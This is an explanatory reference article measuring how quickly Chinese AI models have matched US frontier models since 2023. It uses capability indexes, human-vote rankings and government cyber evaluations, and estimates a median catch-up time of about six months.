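# How often and why Chinese AI developers have caught up with US frontier models since 2023

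## What does it mean for a Chinese model to match a US one?

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models work mostly in the United States and China, and observers have argued since 2023 about how far apart the two groups are. A frontier model is one that holds, or nearly holds, the best overall score at a given date. By the measure of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Seven developers account for most of the releases in the dispute:

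- OpenAI makes the GPT models and the "o" series (o1, o3).
- Anthropic makes Claude, in versions named Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and, since 2026, Mythos and Fable.
- Google makes Gemini through its laboratory Google DeepMind.
- DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, makes the V models and R1.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen.
- Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, makes Kimi.
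- Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes GLM, in part with Tsinghua University.

Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. The US companies mostly keep theirs private and sell access to the models.

### Match, lag and leap

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its results on 35 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) counted K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. However, Moonshot chose the benchmarks. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agentic work (multi-step work with software tools), and none tested long documents or cybersecurity.

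Counting cases requires a rule that does not depend on the developer's choice of tests. A Chinese model *matches* a US model when it scores higher, or at most one point lower, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. By this rule, a developer can match a recent US model within weeks and still be months behind the frontier. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, K3 scores 157.33, which matches Opus 4.8 (157.73), then seven weeks old, but falls short of GPT-5.6 Sol (161.06) and Fable 5 (162.48). Opus 4.8 was not the best US model even when it came out, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.71 in April.

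The distance in time has two definitions, which scaling01 keeps apart. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the US frontier had the score that the best Chinese model has now. The *forward-looking lag* is how long a Chinese model takes, counted from the US release, to reach the score that the US frontier has now. An invented example shows how far they can diverge:

| Month | Release | Score |
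|---|---|---|
| January | US model A | 140 |
| March | US model B | 150 |
| May | Chinese model X | 140 |
| March, next year | Chinese model Y | 150 |

In May, the backward-looking lag is four months, because the US frontier reached X's score in January. The forward-looking lag for the frontier's May score of 150 is twelve months, from B to Y. In May, observers can only forecast this second lag.

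If the data had ended in December, Model B would be an *unresolved case*, a US model that no Chinese model had matched by the end of the data. We would know only that its lag was at least nine months. Leaving out such cases makes Chinese developers look faster than they are, because it excludes slow matches that haven't happened yet.

The backward-looking lag grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model is released, and then it drops. A *leap* is a single Chinese release that shortens the measured lag sharply. The threshold for "sharply" is a choice, so a count of leaps means little without it. Model Y in the table cuts the lag from fourteen months to twelve, so it would not count as a leap under a three-month threshold.

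Chinese and US models seldom get exactly the same score, so the lag between them has to be estimated. One can compare the Chinese model's release date with that of the US model scoring just above or below it, or fit a trend line to each country's models and measure how many months apart the lines are. For K3 on the ECI, scaling01 estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months using the nearest US models and 6.1 months using the trend lines.

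A *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases in which an event happened. Forecasters use it as a starting point. If Chinese developers had matched four of ten earlier US frontier models within six months, the base rate for the eleventh would be 40%. A US model released two months ago can't be counted yet, because the six months haven't passed.

### How the ECI works

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an Epoch AI paper on combining separate benchmarks into one scale. Its statistics are based on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Comparing AI models poses a similar problem because nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and old benchmarks stop being useful once all good models score near 100%.

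The calculation starts from a table of scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts its size at 59 benchmarks and 264 models with a reported ECI. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. Each model gets one ability C, which is its ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that ties them together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model at ECI 140 should score 39% and one at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. The steeper benchmark separates models near its difficulty well but hardly distinguishes among models far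 above or far below it.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, because each estimate depends on the others. A benchmark is rated as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, and a model is rated as able if it does well on hard benchmarks. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through a third that shares benchmarks with both. The fit doesn't use release dates, countries or amounts of computation. A model is included only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

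ECI scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. For a model whose ability is close to a benchmark's difficulty, the formula implies that one ECI point corresponds to about two percentage points on WeirdML and five on ARC-AGI. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the one-point allowance in the definition of a match corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

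Measurement error is larger than that. The 90% confidence intervals for recent models extend two to three points on either side of the score. If two models' scores have independent errors of three points each, the gap between them has an error of about 4.2 points, or more than three and a half months of frontier progress. The uncertainty is then of the same order as the lag when a match is claimed within half a year.

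K3 shows what this does to single cases. It sits 1.1 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, so the rule records a match with the former and none with the latter. On the published intervals, and with errors again treated as independent and bell-shaped, the probability that K3 truly meets the rule is about 82% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 46% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The recorded miss is close to a coin toss. (Models tested on the same benchmarks share some of their error, which cancels in the gap, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller.)

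Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was 1.71 points below OpenAI's o3 in an earlier edition but is 0.95 below in the September 2026 edition, close enough to count as a match, although neither model had changed. A count over many cases is more reliable than any single case, provided the errors don't all run in the same direction. They might, because Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the index overstates the abilities of the many Chinese models that are open-weight.

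### Weighted averages and human votes

Press reports often rely on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of models' scores on a fixed set of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 has nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. People set these weights, whereas the ECI infers from the data how informative each test is. The index's advantage is that all models take the same tests under the same conditions, and anyone can see what goes into the total.

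The drawback is that the tests change between versions. Version 5.0 dropped four evaluations, added three and swapped another for a harder set. Even version 4.1.1, a patch that mainly replaced the grading models, raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, and a lag can be measured across a version change only if someone has rescored the old models.

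scaling01 objects that a hand-weighted average ignores how hard each test is, and reads the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Agentic and coding tests made up 58% of it in July 2026. On that index K3's backward-looking lag came to about one and a half months, against roughly five on the ECI.

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply before seeing the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which is related to the Elo system in chess. The difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Developers can enter unreleased models under codenames and test several variants before choosing one to publish. The votes measure which replies people prefer,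 and that depends on style as well as correctness.

Whether a Chinese model has matched a US one depends on the test, as Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, shows. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, a news item on the release, describes it as nearly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. In Arena's coding contest, it tied with Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 1449 but trailed Opus 4.6 at 1567, a gap at which voters should prefer Opus about two times in three. On the ECI, it is just under seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro and seven to nine behind the other two, or around half a year of frontier progress. The ECI is the best of the three for counting catch-ups over several years because it keeps old and new models on one scale.

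### When the clock starts

A laboratory finishes a model, lets its staff use it, announces it and opens it to customers, and months can pass between the first step and the last. Anthropic, for example, was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model with its *System Card* (2026) on 7 April. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that only selected partners got access at first, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The general public got a model of similar strength on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that block high-risk uses.

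A Chinese model that reached the level of Mythos Preview on 7 January 2027 would have taken more than ten months if counted from the first staff use, nine from the announcement, or seven from the release of Fable 5. OpenAI similarly presented o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025, almost four months later. The level of Mythos Preview is itself an estimate, because Anthropic published a score only on its own variant of the ECI, which scaling01 converted to 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166.

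The best date to use for a model depends on the question. The date a developer finished a model internally comes closest to showing what it knew how to do at the time, but companies rarely publish that date. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so comparing a US completion date with a Chinese release date overstates the lag. The date outsiders could first query a model matters most for judging whether a rival learned from its answers. Public release is the practical choice for counting how often Chinese models caught up, because that date is on record for nearly every model from both countries. A restricted model such as Mythos Preview has only an announcement date.

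### Three causes

Three things might explain a fast match. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a method yields per unit of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The *hardware stock* is the AI chips a developer owns or can rent at a given time. It limits the training compute of the final run and the number of smaller experiments the developer can do beforehand. *Prior investment* is what the developer spent on staff, experiments, data, earlier models and computing clusters before the final training run.

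*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference date. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a method three times as efficient as the reference therefore counts as 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer short of chips can in principle make up the difference with better methods.

Prior investment pays for the clusters in the hardware stock and for the researchers and trial runs that produce efficient methods, so it is not a third factor in that product. Chips bought two years earlier, for example, count as hardware on the day of the final run and as investment in the accounts. Similarly, an analyst who gives a method full credit for a match and also credits the experiments that found it counts the same achievement twice. Some investment does have a separate effect, for instance through data sets and earlier models that the developer reuses.

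The rival explanation is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs or judgements of another, usually stronger, model. From outside, it can look like algorithmic efficiency because the developer gets more capability from the same number of operations, but another company has paid for part of the work.

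## How far behind have Chinese models been since 2023?

Most published estimates put the best Chinese models four to ten months behind the US frontier. Others put the gap at one or two months. These usually date from the weeks after a strong Chinese release and rely on tests that lean towards coding.

### General ability

Epoch AI's seven-month average covers 2023 to about January 2026, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months over that period. It can change quickly. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.26 on the ECI, a level that OpenAI's o3 (146.76) had passed three months earlier. Over the rest of the year, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each released another flagship, and all three scored within a point of that Qwen model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro meanwhile raised the US frontier to 153.99. By mid-December, no Chinese model had outscored o3, which was then eight months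 old.

In a newer set of scores from Epoch AI, which runs to May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has 151.60, between GPT-5 (150) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.45). K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag is between five and eight months.

Epoch AI also reports a lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier Epoch AI analysis. Those figures compare open-weight models from any country with closed models, so they don't measure China's lag directly. The four-month figure is also hard to reconcile with the eight-point gap reported alongside it. Epoch AI likens that gap to the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months.

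CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier. Its performance was close to that of GPT-5, released in August 2025. Like Epoch AI, CAISI used item response theory, but it estimated the difficulty of each question instead of each benchmark. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should therefore solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

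The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap, with the Artificial Analysis index, which shows a roughly constant one, and says CAISI probably has a political agenda. The two charts conflict less than they seem to. When frontier progress speeds up, US developers gain more points in eight months than they used to, so a steady eight-month lag produces a growing gap in points. CAISI describes the US lead as roughly eight months and doesn't claim that it is growing. The Artificial Analysis index also can't exceed 100, which reduces the score differences between strong models.

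Whatever its agenda, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, to rule out mistakes in how it ran the model. Its estimate of an eight-month lag is at the upper end of the ECI's range for K2.6, which came out in the same month as the DeepSeek model.

CAISI's other evaluations also found a lag. In 2025 it placed DeepSeek's models behind US ones, and it called Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at the time but still behind US models. It later judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai announced on 13 June 2026, to be similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

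In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reach the same six-month figure for GLM-5.2 using different tests. They divide the period into three eras and choose separate benchmarks for each. An open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began their "reasoning" era in September 2024. Another took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which began their "agentic" era in November 2025. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

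That conclusion depends on starting the last era with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2, released less than three weeks later, did better on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it. Their earliest era is less informative about China because the model that overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo was American, Meta's Llama 3.1. The main Chinese case from that era is DeepSeek V3, which came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o about seven months after GPT-4o was announced. The Chinese catch-ups in their data took five to eight and a half months. The recent ones were somewhat faster, but four cases are too few to establish that the time is halving.

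### Cybersecurity

NDTV reported in July 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro level on cyber tasks with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV presents this as a result about AI in general, but it covers only cyber tasks.

Tom's Hardware similarly overgeneralized an Epoch AI estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the ECI restricted to cybersecurity and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, scored at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presented this as a gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, a general claim that Barry's figure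 doesn't support.

Kimi K3 did worse on cyber tasks than expected from its general scores. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

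The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what any of the models could do against a defended network.

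UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what the public can get from each country's models is therefore smaller than the gap in ability. The K3 estimate is rough because its overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench.

### Gaps in per cent

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage of the score. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put it at 3% on 5 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. That figure is based on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's earlier figures as 9% for May and 6% for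 June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 puts the gap on Arena at 2.7%.

A percentage gap in scores can't be converted into months, and it shrinks as scores approach the maximum. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of the maximum and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, which makes DeepSeek's shortfall 14% larger. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, according to The Straits Times.

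The percentage gap on Arena has no meaning because the ratings have no natural zero. At a rating near 1500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means voters should prefer the US model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing that prediction.

### One month or five: Kimi K3

K3's results in July 2026 show how much the choice of test matters. Moonshot released the model a week after GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Claude Fable 5.

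| Test | K3's position in July 2026 | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | First | None |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ECI (preliminary, unofficial) | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

The headlines came from the first row. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building web pages) and finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking. Until then, US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, went further in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's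 Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months.

scaling01 calculated the lags on the two indexes. No ECI existed for K3 at the time, so the commentator first estimated one from its Artificial Analysis score and got 158.3. Early results on individual benchmarks from Epoch AI and Moonshot then allowed a direct calculation, which gave 155.5. The score that Epoch AI later published is between the two and leaves K3 between the same pair of US models, so the estimated lag survives the revision.

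The indexes disagree because they test different skills. K3 was strong at the agentic and coding tasks that dominate the Artificial Analysis index, and it matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well models write fast code for AI chips. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included no demanding mathematics test, and K3 trailed a model from the previous December on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The ECI combines coding and mathematics tests. K3 was therefore close to the frontier at programming but about five months behind in general ability.

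Using trend lines instead of the nearest models raises both figures, but this choice matters less. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines give a lag of 2.9 months, about twice the figure from the nearest models. Using trend lines assumes that K3's result was partly luck, which is reasonable for a single release but would hide a real change of pace.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that benchmarks aren't the main reason people believe China is catching up. She points out that evaluations over the previous year consistently showed Chinese models behind. She thinks observers confuse model ability with China's supply of electricity, engineers and data, or with how widely people use its models. Her argument only partly fits the reaction to K3, because K3 led some respected tests.

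### Do developers train for the tests?

A developer can raise its model's score on a public test by training it on similar tasks, without making it much better at anything else. If Chinese developers do this more than US ones, public tests understate how far behind Chinese models are.

Chinese developers' own reports look more flattering than outside tests. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old, while CAISI found it level with an eight-month-old model. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were at most two months old, while CAISI found it level with a six-month-old model. However, Z.ai seems to have meant coding, where CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 highly.

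Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions stay secret. He suggests that Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

CAISI scored V4 Pro on both public and non-public tests. PortBench, which tests whether models can rewrite programs in another language, is not public, and neither are the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used. The other tests in the table are public, except the cyber test, which CAISI built from challenges on a public website.

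| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
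| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, private) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |

V4 Pro is within five points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the first four tests, but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the last three. One would expect this pattern from a model tuned to public tests.

However, OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, lags in much the same way as V4 Pro. It is six points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified and 19 behind on PortBench. Either OpenAI also tuned its small model to public tests, or SWE-Bench Verified no longer separates strong models from middling ones. All four models score between 73% and 81% on it, which suggests that the test has become much less able to distinguish them. The private tests are also harder, so some of the extra lag on them probably comes from their difficulty.

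Developers in both countries commonly train their models for the tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls subtle forms of this the industry standard and reports that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. According to the article, GLM-5.3's published scores are genuine, but the model is probably narrower than Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai's own cyber tests, described in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, are consistent with this. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find and confirm flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which requires working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

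Users' experience also favours the US models. K3 scored above Fable 5 in Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but their firm still prefers Fable for daily work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's better software around the model. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi treats an open model's benchmark scores as an upper limit on its quality and puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind.

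Public tests thus probably understate the lag, by up to four months on Tveit Ihle's figures. It is unclear how much of this understatement comes from developers deliberately training their models for the tests, but CAISI's results for GPT-5.4 mini suggest that a good part of it would remain if none did.

### Finished models that US developers hold back

Lags counted from public release also look shorter when US developers hold back finished models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the public could use Fable 5.

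scaling01 believes that such delays explain much of K3's apparent success. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models in July 2026 because the legal position was uncertain for models with advanced cyber or weapons-related abilities. The commentator presumed that GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 had already finished training. Both models were on Arena's public rankings by November, which makes the presumption plausible without proving it.

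For most models, nobody outside the company knows how long the delay before release was. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the US could add a month to the lag. If the US models nearest to K3 had been held back as long as Mythos was, K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months would become eight to nine months, minus the time Moonshot held K3 before releasing it.

Release delays affect the size of the lag more than its trend. As Cloutier and colleagues point out, OpenAI held back GPT-4 for longer than Anthropic held back Mythos, so these delays can't easily explain why Chinese models caught up faster in 2026.

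### Late November 2026

By late November the gap had widened again on the measures where it had nearly closed. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported that the top three models, including K3, were within three points of one another. The November gap was 28% of the leader's score, whereas Bloomberg Intelligence had found a 3% gap on LiveBench seven weeks earlier.

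Changes to the index account for an unknown part of the difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the version in use in August and GLM-5.2 scored 51 in July, but on version 4.3 they score 51 and 39, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. Both scores fell by 12 points although the models had not changed. GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. Comparing that score with K3.1 Pro's 47 would wrongly suggest that Chinese models had got much worse in three months.

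The gap between Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 stayed at 12 points when the index changed to version 4.3, but later changes may have affected US and Chinese models differently. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis had revised its method again in the preceding weeks and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests. The test it gives as an example, which measures how often models invent facts, was already part of the index in August. Separating the effect of new tests from that of new US models would require scores for the same older models on the latest version of the index.

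Arena's rankings, which don't depend on a fixed set of tests, had moved in the same direction. In the standings for 16 to 22 November (ITHome, 2026), K3 was 22nd in front-end coding, down from first in July. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, was ninth and 73 points behind Fable 5.2, so voters should prefer Fable to it about 60% of the time. Qwen4-Max was 18th in the ranking for agentic work.

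K3 was still the best Chinese model in the overall text ranking, in 22nd place with 1488 points against 1527 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That 2.6% gap is almost the same as the Stanford figure. Text votes are a poor guide to general ability, though, since they put Opus 4.6, from February, level with the brand-new Fable 5.2. K3's position below Opus 4.6 is therefore weak evidence that it lagged by more than nine months.

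Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of three to six months for open-weight models in September. Tom's Hardware expects the overall lag to grow from that range to as much as nine months because of tighter US rules for renting chips abroad and new defences against distillation. Neither the Artificial Analysis scores nor Arena's ratings can confirm this forecast, because neither gives a lag in months for general ability.

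## How often has a Chinese model matched a US one within months?

Chinese developers have typically taken about six months to match a new US record. Between March 2023 and June 2026, 18 US models set an overall record on the ECI. By 1 September 2026, Chinese developers had matched 15 of them, nine within six months but only one within three. GPT-4 was the only one of the 15 that took more than eight months to match.

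The match times, and all the shares and lags derived from them, are this reference's own calculation. Epoch AI publishes the scores and release dates but doesn't pair Chinese models with US ones.

### Eighteen US records

Every score in the table comes from the edition of 1 September 2026. The table starts with GPT-4, which Epoch AI regards as the first true frontier model in its data, and adds each US model that outscored every earlier model. It omits five models that Epoch AI marks as records, including GPT-4.5, because they led only among non-reasoning models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had already scored higher.

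The days run from the US release to that of the first Chinese model to match it.

| US record | Released | ECI | First Chinese match | Released | ECI | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | Qwen2-72B | 7 Jun 2024 | 125.34 | 451 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 129.07 | 203 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 129.07 | 163 |
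| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 129.07 | 129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sep 2024 | 129.07 | 91 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.72 | 130 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 28 May 2025 | 141.97 | 162 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 144.77 | 116 |
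| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 146.11 | 204 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.22 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 Mar 2026 | 149.37 | 236 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 Mar 2026 | 149.37 | 175 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.55 | 182 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.33 | 217 |
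| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.33 | 161 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | none yet | | | over 180 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | none yet | | | over 131 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | none yet | | | over 84 |

The 451-day gap for GPT-4 may be an overestimate. The edition contains no Chinese model from before May 2024 with an ECI above 117.04, but a model with too few benchmark results to receive an ECI could have matched GPT-4 earlier.

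Chinese developers haven't caught up faster since 2024. They took a median of 146 days to match the six records from 2024 and 204 days to match the seven from 2025. They have matched one of the four records from 2026, and the other three are too recent to judge. These figures don't fit Cloutier and colleagues' conclusion that the catch-up time halves with each era.

The one-point allowance makes the 2024 waits look a little too short. The non-reasoning frontier advanced by only six points a year, so a one-point gain took two months then, whereas it takes less than one month now. If a Chinese model has to outscore the US model to count as a match, the median wait becomes 176 days for 2024 and 217 for 2025, which still shows no speed-up.

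Chinese developers had to speed up as much as the frontier did just to stay the same number of months behind. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

### Shares matched within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months

For each period, the simplest base rate counts only the records that were at least that old on 1 September 2026.

| Period | Records old enough | Matched in time | Share |
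|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (91 days) | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| 6 months (183 days) | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| 9 months (274 days) | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| 12 months (365 days) | 11 | 10 | 91% |

The share falls slightly between nine and 12 months because the two rows cover different sets of records, even though any record matched within nine months has also been matched within 12. The method also wastes information, since the six-month row leaves out GPT-5.4 Pro, which had gone 180 days without a match when the data ended, three days short of the cut-off.

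### Using the unresolved cases

The Kaplan-Meier method solves both problems. Medical researchers use it for studies that end while some patients are still alive. It keeps each case in the calculation until observation ends, then removes it without counting it as a success or a failure.

The calculation goes through the waits from shortest to longest. Each time a Chinese model matches a record, it divides the number of records still unmatched by the number unmatched just before. Multiplying the fractions up to a given wait gives the share of records still unmatched after that long.

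1. All 18 records start unmatched. Fable 5 drops out at 84 days because the data end there, which leaves 17.
2. Chinese models match four of the 17 between day 91 and day 130. The share still unmatched is 13/17, or 76%.
3. GPT-5.5 Pro drops out at 131 days, which leaves 12. Chinese models match four of these between day 161 and day 175, so 8/12 remain. The share still unmatched is 76% × 8/12, or 51%.
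4. GPT-5.4 Pro drops out at 180 days, which leaves seven. Qwen3.7-Max matches one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, on day 182. The share still unmatched is 51% × 6/7, or 44%.
5. Chinese models match five of the last six between day 203 and day 236. The share still unmatched is 44% × 1/6, or 7%, and it stays there until the GPT-4 match on day 451.

Chinese developers matched an estimated 6% of US frontier models within three months, 56% within six months and 93% within nine months. The share was still 93% at 12 months. The median wait for a match was 182 days.

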